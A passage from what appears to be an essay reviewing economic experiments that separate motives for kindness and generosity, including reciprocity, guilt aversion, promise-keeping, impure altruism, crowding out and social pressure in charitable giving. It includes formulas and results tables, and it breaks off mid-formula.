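A questionnaire suggests that these last differences may be more than chance. Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich to rate how kind various divisions of 10 Swiss francs would be, from −100 to +100. The students rated 8/2 at about −71 when the other person could also have chosen 5/5 or 2/8, and at −48 when the only alternative was 2/8. With no alternative the rating was −32, and with only worse alternatives it was −9. The ratings follow the same order as the rejection rates.

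Charness and Rabin's responders, by contrast, never destroyed an 800/200 division that nobody had chosen, so the 18 percent figure does not hold across experiments. Levine's theory may also explain these results, because a proposer who prefers 8/2 to 5/5 reveals a more selfish character than one who prefers 8/2 to 10/0. To separate character from intention, an experimenter could tell responders how generous their partner had been to somebody else and then draw the offer at random. Responders would then know their partner's character but have no reason to blame the partner for the offer.

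A related experiment kept the proposer's unkind choice but removed the responder's chance to equalise payoffs by rejecting it. Fehr and Schmidt describe ultimatum games in which proposers chose between 5/5 and 8/2. In the ordinary version, a rejection left both players with nothing, and responders rejected 8/2 in 56 percent of cases. In the other version, a rejection took 2 points from each player, so rejecting 8/2 produced 6/0, which cut the responder's share to zero without narrowing the 6-point gap. Inequality aversion predicts no rejections in this version, but 19 percent of responders still rejected.

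Fehr and Schmidt conclude that roughly a third of the rejections (19 out of 56) are consistent with a pure taste for punishment. This estimate may be too low, because the change also made punishment less effective. By giving up 2 points, a responder could reduce the proposer's payoff by 8 points in the ordinary game but by only 2 in the other. Some responders who wanted to punish may have decided that it was no longer worth giving up 2 points.

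### Letting chance make the offer

In 1995, Blount became the first to remove the proposer's choice. Responders received offers from an ordinary proposer, a computer that picked at random, or a third party with nothing to gain. If people reject low offers only to punish greed, they should accept anything from the computer or the third party. They accepted clearly lower offers from the computer than from an ordinary proposer, though some still rejected the worst ones. But they were no more willing to accept low offers from the third party than from an ordinary proposer, which neither intentions nor character can easily explain.

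Her procedure makes these results hard to interpret. In some treatments, participants decided as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count, so they had put themselves in the proposer's place before judging an offer. In another treatment, the experimenters made the offers themselves, let participants believe the offers came from other people, and paid participants a flat fee whatever they decided.

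Later experiments avoided these problems. Offerman found that people were 67 percent more likely to reduce a partner's payoff when the partner had chosen to hurt them than when a computer had made the choice. Kagel, Kim and Moser had a human proposer divide 100 chips with a responder, and varied whether the proposer knew how much the chips were worth to each player. Each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

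In *Testing theories of fairness* (2008), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher designed a cleaner test that covers rewards as well as punishments. Two players, A and B, start with 12 points each, and each point is worth about 65 cents. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples whatever A gives. B can then give points back to A, one for one, or spend points to punish A. Each point B spends on punishment takes away three of A's.

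In one treatment, A chose the move. In the other, an experimenter determined A's move by rolling two ten-sided dice at each B's desk. The chance of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and Bs in both treatments saw these frequencies. The matching mattered because Bs might have been angry about odds skewed towards bad outcomes. Each B wrote down a response to every possible move before learning the actual one.

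If only payoffs matter, Bs should respond the same way in both treatments. If only intentions matter, they should do nothing when the dice decide. The table shows the average effect of B's response on A's payoff, for 33 Bs who faced a human choice and 23 who faced a dice roll.

| A's move | A chose it | Dice chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Takes 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Does nothing | −0.88 | −0.78 |
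| Gives 3 | +2.64 | −0.30 |
| Gives 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |

Each additional point that A gave, or refrained from taking, improved B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose the move and by about 0.3 points when dice determined it. The smaller effect is significant only at the 10 percent level. The median B neither rewarded nor punished A for any roll of the dice. Every B rewarded or punished at least some moves when A chose, but 30 percent of Bs never did either when dice determined the move.

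These results also affect how to interpret estimates of α and β. In this game, both rewards and punishments close the gap by 2 points for every point B spends, so an inequality-averse B should reward if β is above one half and punish if α is above one half. An economist who saw only how Bs responded when A chose the move would conclude that many Bs had weights that high, and would predict rewards and punishments when dice chose the move too. In fact they mostly disappeared, so much of the apparent dislike of inequality was a response to A's choice.

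Some of it may still be a dislike of inequality, because 39 percent of the Bs who faced dice rewarded or punished in a consistent direction. That share may be too low because the experiment asked Bs for their responses in advance. A referee pointed out that people can easily imagine being angry at a person but may get angry about bad luck only when it happens to them. Asking in advance would then hide part of the reaction to the dice and exaggerate the importance of intentions.

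The individual responses are also a problem for theories with a single taste for reciprocity. Among the Bs who faced human choices, 40 percent both rewarded and punished, but 21 percent only rewarded and 15 percent only punished. Fehr and Schmidt's theory assumes that α is at least as large as β, so it cannot account for people who only reward.

### Why kindness has been harder to measure than unkindness

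Several earlier experiments had found that intentions matter little when people return a favour. In Charness's experiment, employers set some workers' wages and chance set the rest. Workers put in more effort for higher wages in both cases. When the employer rather than chance had set the wage, they put in slightly less effort for a low wage and no more for a high one, as if they punished employers for choosing a low wage but did not reward them for choosing a high one.

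In an experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, a first mover could give up 100 units to raise the second mover's payoff by 400. In a control treatment, the first mover had only the less generous option. Second movers were slightly kinder to first movers who had no choice than to those who had chosen to be generous, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith found the opposite in 2003. In their game, two thirds of second movers were kind to a first mover who had chosen to trust them, but only one third were kind when the first mover had been forced to trust them.

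Falk and colleagues offer several reasons why studies like those of Charness and Bolton might have missed the effect. Rewards in these experiments increased the total payoff, so people who cared about efficiency would have given them regardless of intentions. Some of the experiments ran for ten rounds with changing partners, which adds noise. First movers could only be more or less kind, whereas in the 2008 game they could also do harm. That game changed all of these features, so its stronger result does not show which one had obscured the effect. Fehr and Schmidt knew the main results from an early version of the paper but still concluded that inequality aversion and concern for efficiency explain more of kind behaviour than reciprocity does.

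Cox's design of 2004 tries to measure how much each motive contributes to behaviour in a trust game. It has three treatments:

- In treatment A, people play the ordinary trust game.
- In treatment B, first movers can send money but second movers can't return any. Whatever first movers send here cannot be an investment, so the extra that they send in treatment A measures trust.
- In treatment C, second movers start from the amounts that first movers produced in treatment A, but the experimenter sets those amounts. If a first mover in treatment A turned $10 each into $5 and $25, a pair in treatment C simply starts with $5 and $25.

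Second movers in treatment C have no favor to repay, so anything they hand over reflects altruism or a dislike of inequality. The extra that second movers return in treatment A measures reciprocity. Fehr and Schmidt report that second movers returned about a third more in treatment A than in treatment C. If so, roughly a quarter of the money returned in an ordinary trust game is a response to having been trusted, and people would have handed over the rest anyway.

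But a first mover who sends $5 has been generous and probably also expects something back, whereas the first mover in treatment C has made no such choice and may expect nothing. The quarter could therefore reflect either gratitude for the gift or reluctance to disappoint the giver.

### Guilt aversion

Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Suppose a player believes the other person expects to receive *m* and gives them *m*′ instead. A simple version of the player's utility is

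*U* = own payoff − *G* × max(*m* − *m*′, 0)

where *G* measures how much a dollar of disappointment bothers the player. The player need not know what the other person really expects. The relevant quantity is a belief about a belief, which economists call a second-order belief.

Charness and Dufwenberg tested this idea in a trust game published in 2006. Player A can opt out, which gives both players $5, or leave the decision to player B. B can then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A a five-in-six chance of $12. Rolling the die costs B $4 and is worth $10 to A on average. The die also partly hides B's choice, because if A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B kept the $14 or the roll was unlucky.

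Let *p* be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B rolling the die. B then thinks A expects $10*p*, so B would feel guilt worth 10*Gp* for not rolling. B rolls if this guilt exceeds the $4 cost of rolling. If *G* = 0.6, *p* has to be above two thirds. The same person will therefore roll for a partner who seems confident and keep the money from one who seems doubtful, even though the payoffs are identical. Neither inequality aversion nor altruism predicts this difference.

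When Bs could send A a written message before the game, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44 to 67 percent, and As were more willing to leave the decision to them. Compared with other Bs, those who rolled also believed that A expected it more. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that a promise raises A's expectations, B knows this, and B would therefore feel guiltier about keeping the money.

Guilt aversion cannot explain why people want to hurt each other, as Fehr and Schmidt note, so it cannot account for a large part of the earlier evidence, including rejected ultimatum offers and the punishments in the 2008 game. Even for kind acts, there are two other explanations of what Charness and Dufwenberg found. People may keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. And what people plan to do may influence what they think others expect, rather than the reverse.

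### Promises made by somebody else

A promise normally raises the recipient's expectations and also binds the person who made it. To separate these effects, Vanberg (2008) needed decision-makers whose partners had high expectations because of someone else's promise. Participants exchanged messages in pairs before learning who would make the decision. Vanberg then gave half of the decision-makers a new partner. These decision-makers knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their new partner. The recipients did not know about the switch, so their expectations stayed the same.

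If guilt explains promise-keeping, decision-makers switched to a new partner should treat someone who holds another person's promise as well as they would treat someone they had made the promise to themselves. But about 73 percent of people who had made a promise to their current partner chose the generous option, compared with about 54 percent of those whose new partner held a promise from someone else. That 54 percent was close to the rate among people whose new partner had received no promise. Decision-makers' beliefs about what recipients expected did not account for the difference between 73 and 54 percent. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

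Expectations can still matter. In a complementary experiment in 2017, Ederer and Stremitzer left the promises in place and randomly varied how much recipients could expect from them. People who had made a promise were more likely to keep it when the recipient expected more. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that expectations affect people only once they have made a promise, which would fit both their own results and Vanberg's. A model in which *G* is a fixed number would then be wrong, because *G* would be near zero until the person made a promise.

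### Telling people what the other person expects

The other problem is the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Suppose half of all second movers always return $10 and half always return nothing, and neither group cares about anybody's expectations. Because of this effect, the generous ones would report that their partner expects about $10, and the selfish ones that their partner expects little. An experimenter would find a strong correlation between second-order beliefs and generosity even though nobody was acting out of guilt.

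In 2010 Ellingsen, Johannesson, Tjøtta and Torsvik removed this source of correlation. They asked recipients in dictator and trust games how much they expected, and told decision-makers the answer before they chose. The recipients did not know their answers would be passed on, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Decision-makers no longer had to guess, so they could not project their own plans onto their partners, and the correlation between expectations and generosity fell almost to zero.

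An average effect of zero can hide people who respond in opposite directions, as Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner argued in 2015. They proposed that some people dislike falling short of expectations while others enjoy exceeding them. Someone who wants to give a pleasant surprise may give more to a person who expects little, since even a modest gift will be a surprise. In their dictator games, higher expectations led some dictators to give more and others to give less, and these strong individual effects largely cancelled out in the average. Ellingsen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against guilt aversion as a description of people in general, but weaker evidence against it as a motive that some people have.

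None of the people in Ellingsen and colleagues' experiment had promised anything, so Ederer and Stremitzer's explanation would also account for the missing effect.

### The hidden-multiplier trust game

Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey designed a trust game in 2019 to find out which motive each person has. An investor starts with 10 tokens and sends some of them to a trustee, believing that the experimenter will multiply them by four. The true multiplier is two, four or six. Only the trustee knows which, and the trustee also knows what the investor believes. The investor's expectations therefore stay the same while the amount to be divided changes.

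Suppose the investor sends all 10 tokens, the trustee has no other money, and both consider an equal split fair. The investor believes the trustee received 40 tokens and expects 20 back. The table shows how much each type of trustee returns if the motive outweighs the cost.

| True multiplier | Tokens received | Inequality averse | Guilt averse | Opportunist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
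| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The middle row is the ordinary trust game, in which the first three types do the same thing. In the other two rows, the inequality-averse trustee bases the return on the amount that really arrived, while the guilt-averse trustee returns what the investor expects, even if that is everything. The opportunist uses whichever standard lets them return less. They return half of what really arrived when the multiplier is low, and what the investor expects when it is high.

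Van Baar and colleagues found all four types. No model with a single fixed motive describes the opportunists. Averaging over these people would be misleading, since the result might resemble a mixture of guilt and inequality aversion that few of them have. In 2020 van Baar and other co-authors combined three studies that used this kind of game and found that the shares of the types were similar in each. The types also matched the participants' own accounts of how they had decided.

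A value learner playing on the trustee's behalf could change the right amount to return by being open with the investor. If it told the investor beforehand that 60 tokens would arrive, the investor would expect 30 back, and a guilt-averse trustee who had wanted to return 20 would now want to return 30.

The game cannot distinguish guilt aversion from a desire to look fair. A trustee who only wants to look fair will also return 20 tokens every time, because the investor thinks that 20 is half. An experimenter could separate the two by telling the trustee in advance that the investor will learn the true multiplier after the game. The investor would still expect 20 tokens when the trustee decided, so guilt aversion would still predict 20. A trustee who wanted to look fair would have to return 30 when the multiplier was six, but only 10 when it was two.

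## Changing how much others give

Someone who gives $20 to a food bank raises its income by $20 and also performs a $20 act of giving. The two amounts are equal in every donation, so no number of donations can show which one the donor cares about. Gifts from other people separate the two, because they raise the food bank's income without being the donor's own act. Variation A in the four-theory example worked this way, with a stranger who already had $5.

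### Impure altruism

*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) models impure altruists, donors motivated by both altruism and warm glow. Let *w* be the donor's income, *g* the donor's gift and *R* the total everyone else gives. The donor keeps *x* = *w* − *g*, and the charity receives *T* = *R* + *g*. A pure altruist cares about *x* and *T*, a pure warm-glow giver cares about *x* and *g*, and an impure altruist cares about all three.

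Suppose the government taxes the donor one dollar and passes it to the charity, so that *w* falls by one and *R* rises by one. Adding the two equations gives *x* + *T* = *w* + *R*, which means that a pure altruist is really dividing the sum *w* + *R* between themselves and the charity. The tax doesn't change this sum, so the pure altruist wants the same *x* and *T* as before. Since *R* has gone up by a dollar, *g* has to go down by exactly a dollar. Economists call this reduction crowding out, and here it is complete. (The donor must have been giving at least a dollar to begin with, since nobody can give less than nothing.)

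An impure altruist cuts the gift by less than a dollar. At the best gift, one more dollar is worth the same to the donor kept or given. If the donor cut the gift by a full dollar, *x* and *T* would return to their old levels, so a further dollar would be worth as much as before both to keep and to add to the charity's total. But *g* would be a dollar lower, and giving another dollar means more to someone who has given less. That dollar would then be worth more given than kept, so a full-dollar cut is too large.

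To find out how much less, assume that the three sources of utility simply add up. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the rates at which another dollar loses value as *x*, *T* and *g* grow, and let *c* be the cut in the gift. The donor then keeps 1 − *c* dollars less than before, and the charity receives 1 − *c* more. The value of keeping a dollar rises by *A*(1 − *c*), while the value of giving one changes by *Cc* − *B*(1 − *c*). These have to be equal, so

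*c* = (*A* + *B*)/(*A* + *B* + *C*)

If the donor feels no warm glow, *C* is zero and the donor cuts the gift by the full dollar. *B* is zero for a donor without altruism, who cuts the gift by *A*/(*A* + *C*) of a dollar. That is less than the full dollar, but it is still more than zero because the tax has made the donor poorer.

The test requires the tax. If *R* rose by a dollar and the donor's income stayed the same, *w* + *R* would rise by a dollar. A pure altruist would want to spend part of that dollar on the charity, and so would also cut the gift by less than a dollar.

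### The first laboratory tests

Early studies of real charities found crowding out of between 5 and 28 percent. These figures are weak evidence about donors' motives, because a charity that receives a government grant may also do less fundraising.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested crowding out in the laboratory with 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot. Given the payoffs, players who cared only about money would each contribute three. In some sessions a tax committed two of each player's tokens to the pot, so these players should have added only one more. Counting the taxed tokens, players in these sessions contributed 0.57 tokens more on average than players without the tax, which makes crowding out 71.5 percent. In the last round that each group played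 together, it was 84 percent. Crowding out may have fallen short of 100 percent partly because players who wanted to contribute nothing couldn't undo the tax.

In 1998 Bolton and Katok gave some dictators $18 and their recipients $2, and gave other dictators $15 and their recipients $5. Pure altruists would give $3 less in the second case, but the average gift fell by less than that. Later estimates of crowding out ranged from zero to complete, and one experiment that repeated Andreoni's design found complete crowding out. Researchers usually took incomplete crowding out as evidence for impure altruism.

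### Why a single measurement misleads

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, showed that this inference is unsafe. Their formula for an impure altruist is

*U* = (1 − *a* − *b*) ln *x* + *a* ln *T* + *b* ln *g*

where *a* is the weight on the charity's total and *b* is the weight on the donor's own gift. The table applies it to four donors. The first two columns of results are for donors with $40 when others give $10. In the last column others' gifts rise from $28 to $34, while the donor's income falls from $46 to $40.

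| Weight on total (*a*) | Weight on own gift (*b*) | Gift | Crowding out when others give $10 | Crowding out from $28 to $34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.01 | $4.74 | 80% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | $16.43 | 80% | 57% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | $26.74 | 80% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.80 | $32.00 | 80% | 80% |

When others give $10, the donor who cares almost entirely about the charity's total and the donor who doesn't care about it at all react to the tax in exactly the same way. An experimenter who measured crowding out only at this level could not tell them apart by their reactions. Their gifts differ in size, but using that difference to distinguish them requires trusting the exact formula.

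Impure altruism predicts that crowding out is lower when others give more, which an experiment could show to be false. The prediction follows because another dollar matters less to a charity that already has plenty. In the expression for *c*, *B* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, while *C* rises because the donor is giving less. The donor's altruism is as strong as before, but it has less influence on whether they give one more dollar.

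### Books for children after a fire

To test the prediction, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues needed a charity whose total income they controlled. They arranged with a Pennsylvania chapter of the American Red Cross to give books to children whose homes had just burned down. The chapter already gave families shelter, clothing, toiletries and a meal, but nothing for the children. The experimenters paired each of 85 students with a different child and told the student that a foundation would spend a fixed amount on that child's books. The student could add to that amount, but nobody else would contribute.

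Each student made six decisions, and the experimenters picked one at random to carry out. In four of them the student had $40 and the foundation gave $4, $10, $28 or $34. In the other two the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4 or $28. The students gave $20.82 on average. One never gave anything and five always gave everything.

| Foundation's gift | Student's money | Fall in student's gift per extra dollar from the foundation |
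|---|---|---|
| $4 to $10 | $46 to $40 | 97 cents |
| $28 to $34 | $46 to $40 | 82 cents |
| $4 to $10 | $40 throughout | 64 cents |
| $28 to $34 | $40 throughout | 42 cents |

The estimates correct for students who gave nothing or everything and so could not adjust freely. Without this correction, the first two figures are 94 and 77 cents. At the low level, 97 cents is statistically indistinguishable from a full dollar, so an experimenter who tested only that level would have concluded that the students were pure altruists. At the high level, crowding out is significantly less than complete.

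The evidence that crowding out falls is weaker. When Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated both levels together, the fall was 18 percentage points, with a *p*-value of 0.07. The last two rows of the table give stronger support. Students with an extra $6 gave away about a third of it, so a pure altruist should have responded to $6 from the foundation by cutting the gift by about $4, at either level. The students did so at the low level, but cut by clearly less at the high one (*p* = 0.013). A pure warm-glow giver would not have cut the gift at all in either row.

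The formula, fitted to all the decisions, gives a weight of 0.594 on the child's books and 0.021 on the student's own gift, so warm glow accounts for about 3 percent of the students' overall generosity. Separate estimates for each student classify 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as pure warm-glow givers. The other 7 made choices too extreme to estimate. Each student made only six decisions, which is few for estimating two weights, so any one student's classification is uncertain. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues expect the balance between altruism and warm glow to differ by cause, and doubt that their figures would predict gifts to someone's old university.

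Even a small weight on warm glow can dominate behaviour when a charity is large. With the estimated weights, a donor with $40 gives about $4.17 when others give $100, and $3.86 when others give $110. A value learner trained only on these gifts would probably infer that the donor likes to give about a tenth of their money and responds little to what others give. If the others then stopped giving, it would still give about $4 on the donor's behalf, although the donor would want to give $24.60.

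The experiment cannot show that the students' concern for the children was altruism rather than inequality aversion. Someone who wants to end up with the same amount as the child would give $21 when they have $46 and the foundation gives $4, and $15 when they have $40 and the foundation gives $10. Their gift falls by the full $6 that the foundation adds, as a pure altruist's would, because both care only about final payoffs. The students gave more than the $12 average needed to equalise the money, which is some reason to favour altruism. But they might reasonably have counted the loss of the child's home as well, in which case inequality aversion could also explain the larger gifts.

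### Testing the motives without a formula

The estimated weights depend on the logarithms in the formula. Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen (*Testing motives for charitable giving*, 2014) avoided this dependence by asking whether *any* utility function of a given type could explain all of a person's choices. They assumed only that people prefer more of what they care about and, roughly, prefer mixtures to extremes.

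A person can fail such a test by making contradictory choices. Suppose a donor with $10 gives $8 to a charity and keeps $2. Later the donor has $6, the experimenter triples each dollar given, and the donor gives $1, so the charity gets $3 and the donor keeps $5. In each decision, the donor could have had the other outcome with money left over, so someone who cares only about their own money and their own gift would not make both choices. But if somebody else had given the charity $6 before the second decision, its total would have been $9. The donor could not have kept $5 and brought the total to $9 in the first decision, so a pure altruist could make both choices.

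Deb and colleagues gave students at Williams College 20 decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and a local river conservation group. The value of a token to the student and to the group varied. Before each decision, students saw how much an earlier participant had kept and given when facing the same choice, and the group received that person's gift as well. The table shows the share of students whose 20 choices fit each model. The last column shows how often random choices would fit, to check whether a model is so flexible that it fits almost anything.

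| Model | What the donor cares about besides their own money | All 119 students | The 92 who ever gave | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow | Own gift | 50% | 35% | 0.04% |
| Pure altruism | Total | 58% | 46% | 0.3% |
| Impure altruism | Total and own gift | 74% | 66% | 1.7% |
| Relative donation | Total, and own gift compared with the other person's | 84% | 79% | 3.9% |
| Relative consumption | Total, and money kept compared with the other person's | 86% | 82% | 4.6% |

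The 27 students who never gave fit every model, so the column without them is more informative. Impure altruism fits much better than either motive alone, and its extra flexibility accounts for very little of the improvement. This result agrees with the book experiment without relying on its formula. But a third of the students who gave made choices that no impure altruist would make, and adding a comparison with the earlier participant explained many of them.

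Deb and colleagues also ran the experiment with 36 students who saw amounts that the experimenters had made up. For these students, the comparison models did no better than impure altruism after an adjustment for flexibility. The group is small, but the result suggests that people use a fellow student's gift as a guide to how much to give, as well as counting it toward the total. The foundation in the book experiment was less likely to have this effect because it was not a peer facing the same choice.

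In a field experiment, Adena, Huck and Rasul found that a utility function based only on a person's own consumption and own gift could explain the choices of at least 80 percent of people. These people may not be warm-glow givers, because the same function would also explain the choices of an altruist who takes others' gifts as fixed. For that altruist, the total given depends only on their own gift.

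### Taxes and gifts in a brain scanner

Another way to separate the motives is to remove the donor's choice. A tax that goes to a food bank should please a pure altruist somewhat but produce no warm glow. Harbaugh et al. (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while they watched transfers between their own account and a food bank's. Half the transfers were compulsory, and the women could accept or reject the others.

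Compulsory payments to the food bank increased activity in the ventral striatum, an area that also responded when the women received money themselves. Harbaugh et al. used the responses to compulsory transfers to predict voluntary giving. The ten women who responded more strongly to money for the food bank than to money for themselves accepted 58 percent of the voluntary transfers that cost them money. The other nine accepted 31 percent. Warm glow cannot easily explain these predictions, because they came from transfers that nobody had chosen.

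Voluntary transfers produced more activity in reward areas than compulsory ones, and the women rated them about 10 percent more satisfying. This difference could reflect warm glow, but it could also reflect pleasure at keeping money, because the women could refuse voluntary transfers and refused 55 percent of those that would have cost them money. Harbaugh et al. therefore repeated the comparison with the payoffs set to zero whenever a woman refused. The difference in activity remained in some of the areas, including the caudate on both sides of the brain.

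It is less certain that this remaining difference is a pleasure in *giving*. Earlier studies had found that these areas respond more to rewards that people bring about by their own actions, even when no charity is involved, so the women may have enjoyed making a choice, whatever they chose. An experimenter could test this by checking whether free choice adds as much activity in these areas when the decision affects only the participant's own money. With 19 participants, the study is also too small to measure the relative strength of the two motives.

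### Doubts about the foundation and the meaning of warm glow

All crowding-out experiments rely on participants believing what they are told about other people's gifts. Suppose a pure altruist in the book experiment had not believed that the foundation would pay. Moving from $46 and a promised $4 to $40 and a promised $10 would have seemed like losing $6. The student would have cut the gift by about $2, which looks like strong warm glow. Participants might also suspect that somebody else would make up for a small gift, in which case they would not see others' giving as fixed.

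Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues took unusual care over this. They told students that no other donor provided books, and one student in each session watched the experimenters prepare the payments and posted the cheques to the Red Cross. Students would have found it hard to doubt that the money arrived, but they could still have thought that the child's relatives would buy books.

How participants think about the tax also matters. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston found in 2005 that crowding out was either zero or complete, depending on how they described the tax. One possible reason is that some people count a tax as part of their own giving when the description draws attention to it. A warm-glow giver who counted the tax this way would cut the voluntary gift by the full amount of the tax and look like a pure altruist.

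Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show what warm glow is. In the model, it is whatever makes a person's own gift matter apart from the total, and Andreoni's 1990 paper mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as well as pleasure. When *a* is zero, the formula predicts that the donor gives a fixed share *b* of their income. Someone who gives away a tenth of their income out of religious duty also gives a fixed share, and may not enjoy it at all. If *b* is a tenth, both donors would cut their gift by 10 cents after a one-dollar tax, however much others give.

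Evren and Minardi (2011) proposed a narrower definition, in which a person feels warm glow if they value having a selfish option even when they don't plan to take it. On this view, giving is satisfying only if the giver could have kept the money. Someone who gives under social pressure might prefer not to have the choice, and would perhaps pay to avoid being asked.

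## Letting people avoid or hide the choice to give

Some people who give would rather not have been asked, and an experimenter can identify them by letting them leave the game. Suppose a dictator with $10 can instead leave with $9, in which case the recipient gets nothing and never hears about the game. A selfish person should stay and keep the $10. Someone who cares about the recipient should also stay, because they could keep the same $9 and give the recipient $1. Inequality aversion, efficiency concern and warm glow are also reasons to stay. Image concern and guilt aversion can be reasons to leave, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing and can't think badly of the dictator.

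The same reasoning applies to avoiding information. If finding out is free, someone who wants to help gains from learning which option helps, but someone who wants to appear generous may prefer not to know.

### Paying to leave quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, ran this test at Carnegie Mellon University. Forty dictators decided how to divide $10 and only then learned that they could take $9 and leave. Eleven left, as did 9 of 21 in a second experiment. Across both experiments, 17 of the 43 dictators who had decided to give something (40 percent) took back the gift and left. Three who had planned to give nothing also left, although it cost them a dollar.

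Dictators might have left to escape responsibility, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Dana and colleagues therefore had 24 other dictators play a private version, in which recipients got any gift with a note thanking them for their time and never learned that somebody had chosen the amount. These dictators had the same reasons to escape responsibility or please the experimenters, but only one left.

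Dana and colleagues explain both kinds of leaver with a formula like the earlier one for guilt aversion, except that giving more than expected also bothers the dictator:

*U* = 10 − *g* − *a*|*e* − *g*|

Here *g* is the gift, *e* is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and *a* is the strength of the motive. Suppose *e* is $5. A dictator with *a* above 1 gives $5 and has a utility of 5, while one with *a* below 1 gives nothing and has a utility of 10 − 5*a*. Leaving gives a utility of 9, so everyone with *a* above 0.2 prefers to leave, including some who would have given nothing. The experiment can't show whether these people feared disappointing the recipient or looking selfish, because leaving prevents both.

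Dictators still gave about 62 percent of the money they had first offered after getting the chance to leave. Those who stayed may have had motives other than altruism. Some may have enjoyed giving, and someone who gives $1 for appearances keeps $9, the same amount as by leaving. People who want to think well of themselves may also stay, since they would know that they had walked away.

The private game is close to variation B in the four-theory table, where image concern predicts no gift. Dictators in the private game gave $1.79 on average, about two thirds of the $2.67 they gave in the ordinary game, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

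### Staying out and blaming chance

People in these experiments didn't know beforehand that they would be able to opt out. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) let people decide in advance whether to enter a dictator game. Many people who shared when they had to play chose not to play when they had the option. Experiments that people can avoid may therefore attract an unusual group. If entering pays a dollar more than staying out, a selfish person enters and keeps the money, while someone who would feel obliged to give $3 stays away. The people who enter could then look less generous than the wider population, even though some of those who stayed away would have given only reluctantly.

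Gaertner had found something similar outside the laboratory in 1973. A caller whose voice suggested he was African American pretended to have dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and asked the person who answered to call a tow truck for him. White liberals were more likely than white conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) instead let dictators hide their choice behind chance. With some probability, chance replaced the dictator's decision with a gift of zero. Recipients knew the probability but not whether chance had intervened. Suppose 40 percent of dictators choose to give nothing. If chance intervenes a quarter of the time, the probability that a gift of zero came from the dictator's decision rather than from chance is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.25), or 55 percent. If chance intervenes three quarters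 of the time, that probability falls to 12 percent.

A dictator who cares only about payoffs should give the same amount however often chance intervenes, because the decision matters only when it doesn't. But as chance intervened more often, more dictators gave nothing and fewer gave half. When Andreoni and Bernheim changed the fixed gift to $1, dictators tended to give $1 instead of nothing. This makes it unlikely that chance had just made people more selfish, since a selfish dictator would have kept that dollar too. Some of the remaining equal splits may still have come from concern about image, because recipients could not rule out that a low gift was deliberate.

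### A fundraiser at the door

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) studied avoidance in ordinary life. In 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago, collecting for either a well-known local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in another state. One group of households got no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with an added box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

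If people like giving to these charities, a flyer should bring more of them to the door, and the box should make no difference. If they give under pressure, the flyer should keep some of them away, and the box should keep away even more. The table combines the two charities. The first column shows the actual averages, and I calculated the other columns by adding each flyer's estimated effect to those averages.

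| Share of households that | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 40.9% | 37.0% | 31.2% |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

The plain flyer hardly changed giving, perhaps because the willing givers it attracted roughly offset the reluctant ones it drove away. The box cut small gifts by almost half and left large ones nearly unchanged. This pattern fits social pressure, since a small gift is enough to get rid of a solicitor. It fits less well with the idea that the box made the charities look disreputable, because that should have reduced large gifts too.

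People might also have wanted to help the charity but disliked talking to strangers at the door. They could have given by post or online, but only one household did. This is evidence against pure altruism, though people may get a warm glow only from giving in person. Concern for reputation doesn't easily explain the results either, because between 10 and 12 percent of households ticked the box even though the solicitor and possibly the neighbours could see it.

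The evidence that the box reduced giving is weaker than the evidence that it made people less likely to answer the door. In the raw figures, households that got a flyer with the box gave to the hospital slightly more often than those that got no flyer (7.9 against 6.8 percent). The drop in giving appears only after adjusting for the solicitor, the day and the place, which was necessary because not every treatment ran on every day. Even then, the drop is significant at the 5 percent level only when the two charities are combined.

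### Putting a price on saying no

To estimate the strength of each motive, DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a utility function that can be written as

*U* = *W* − *g* + *a* ln(Γ + *g*) − *S* × max(10 − *g*, 0)

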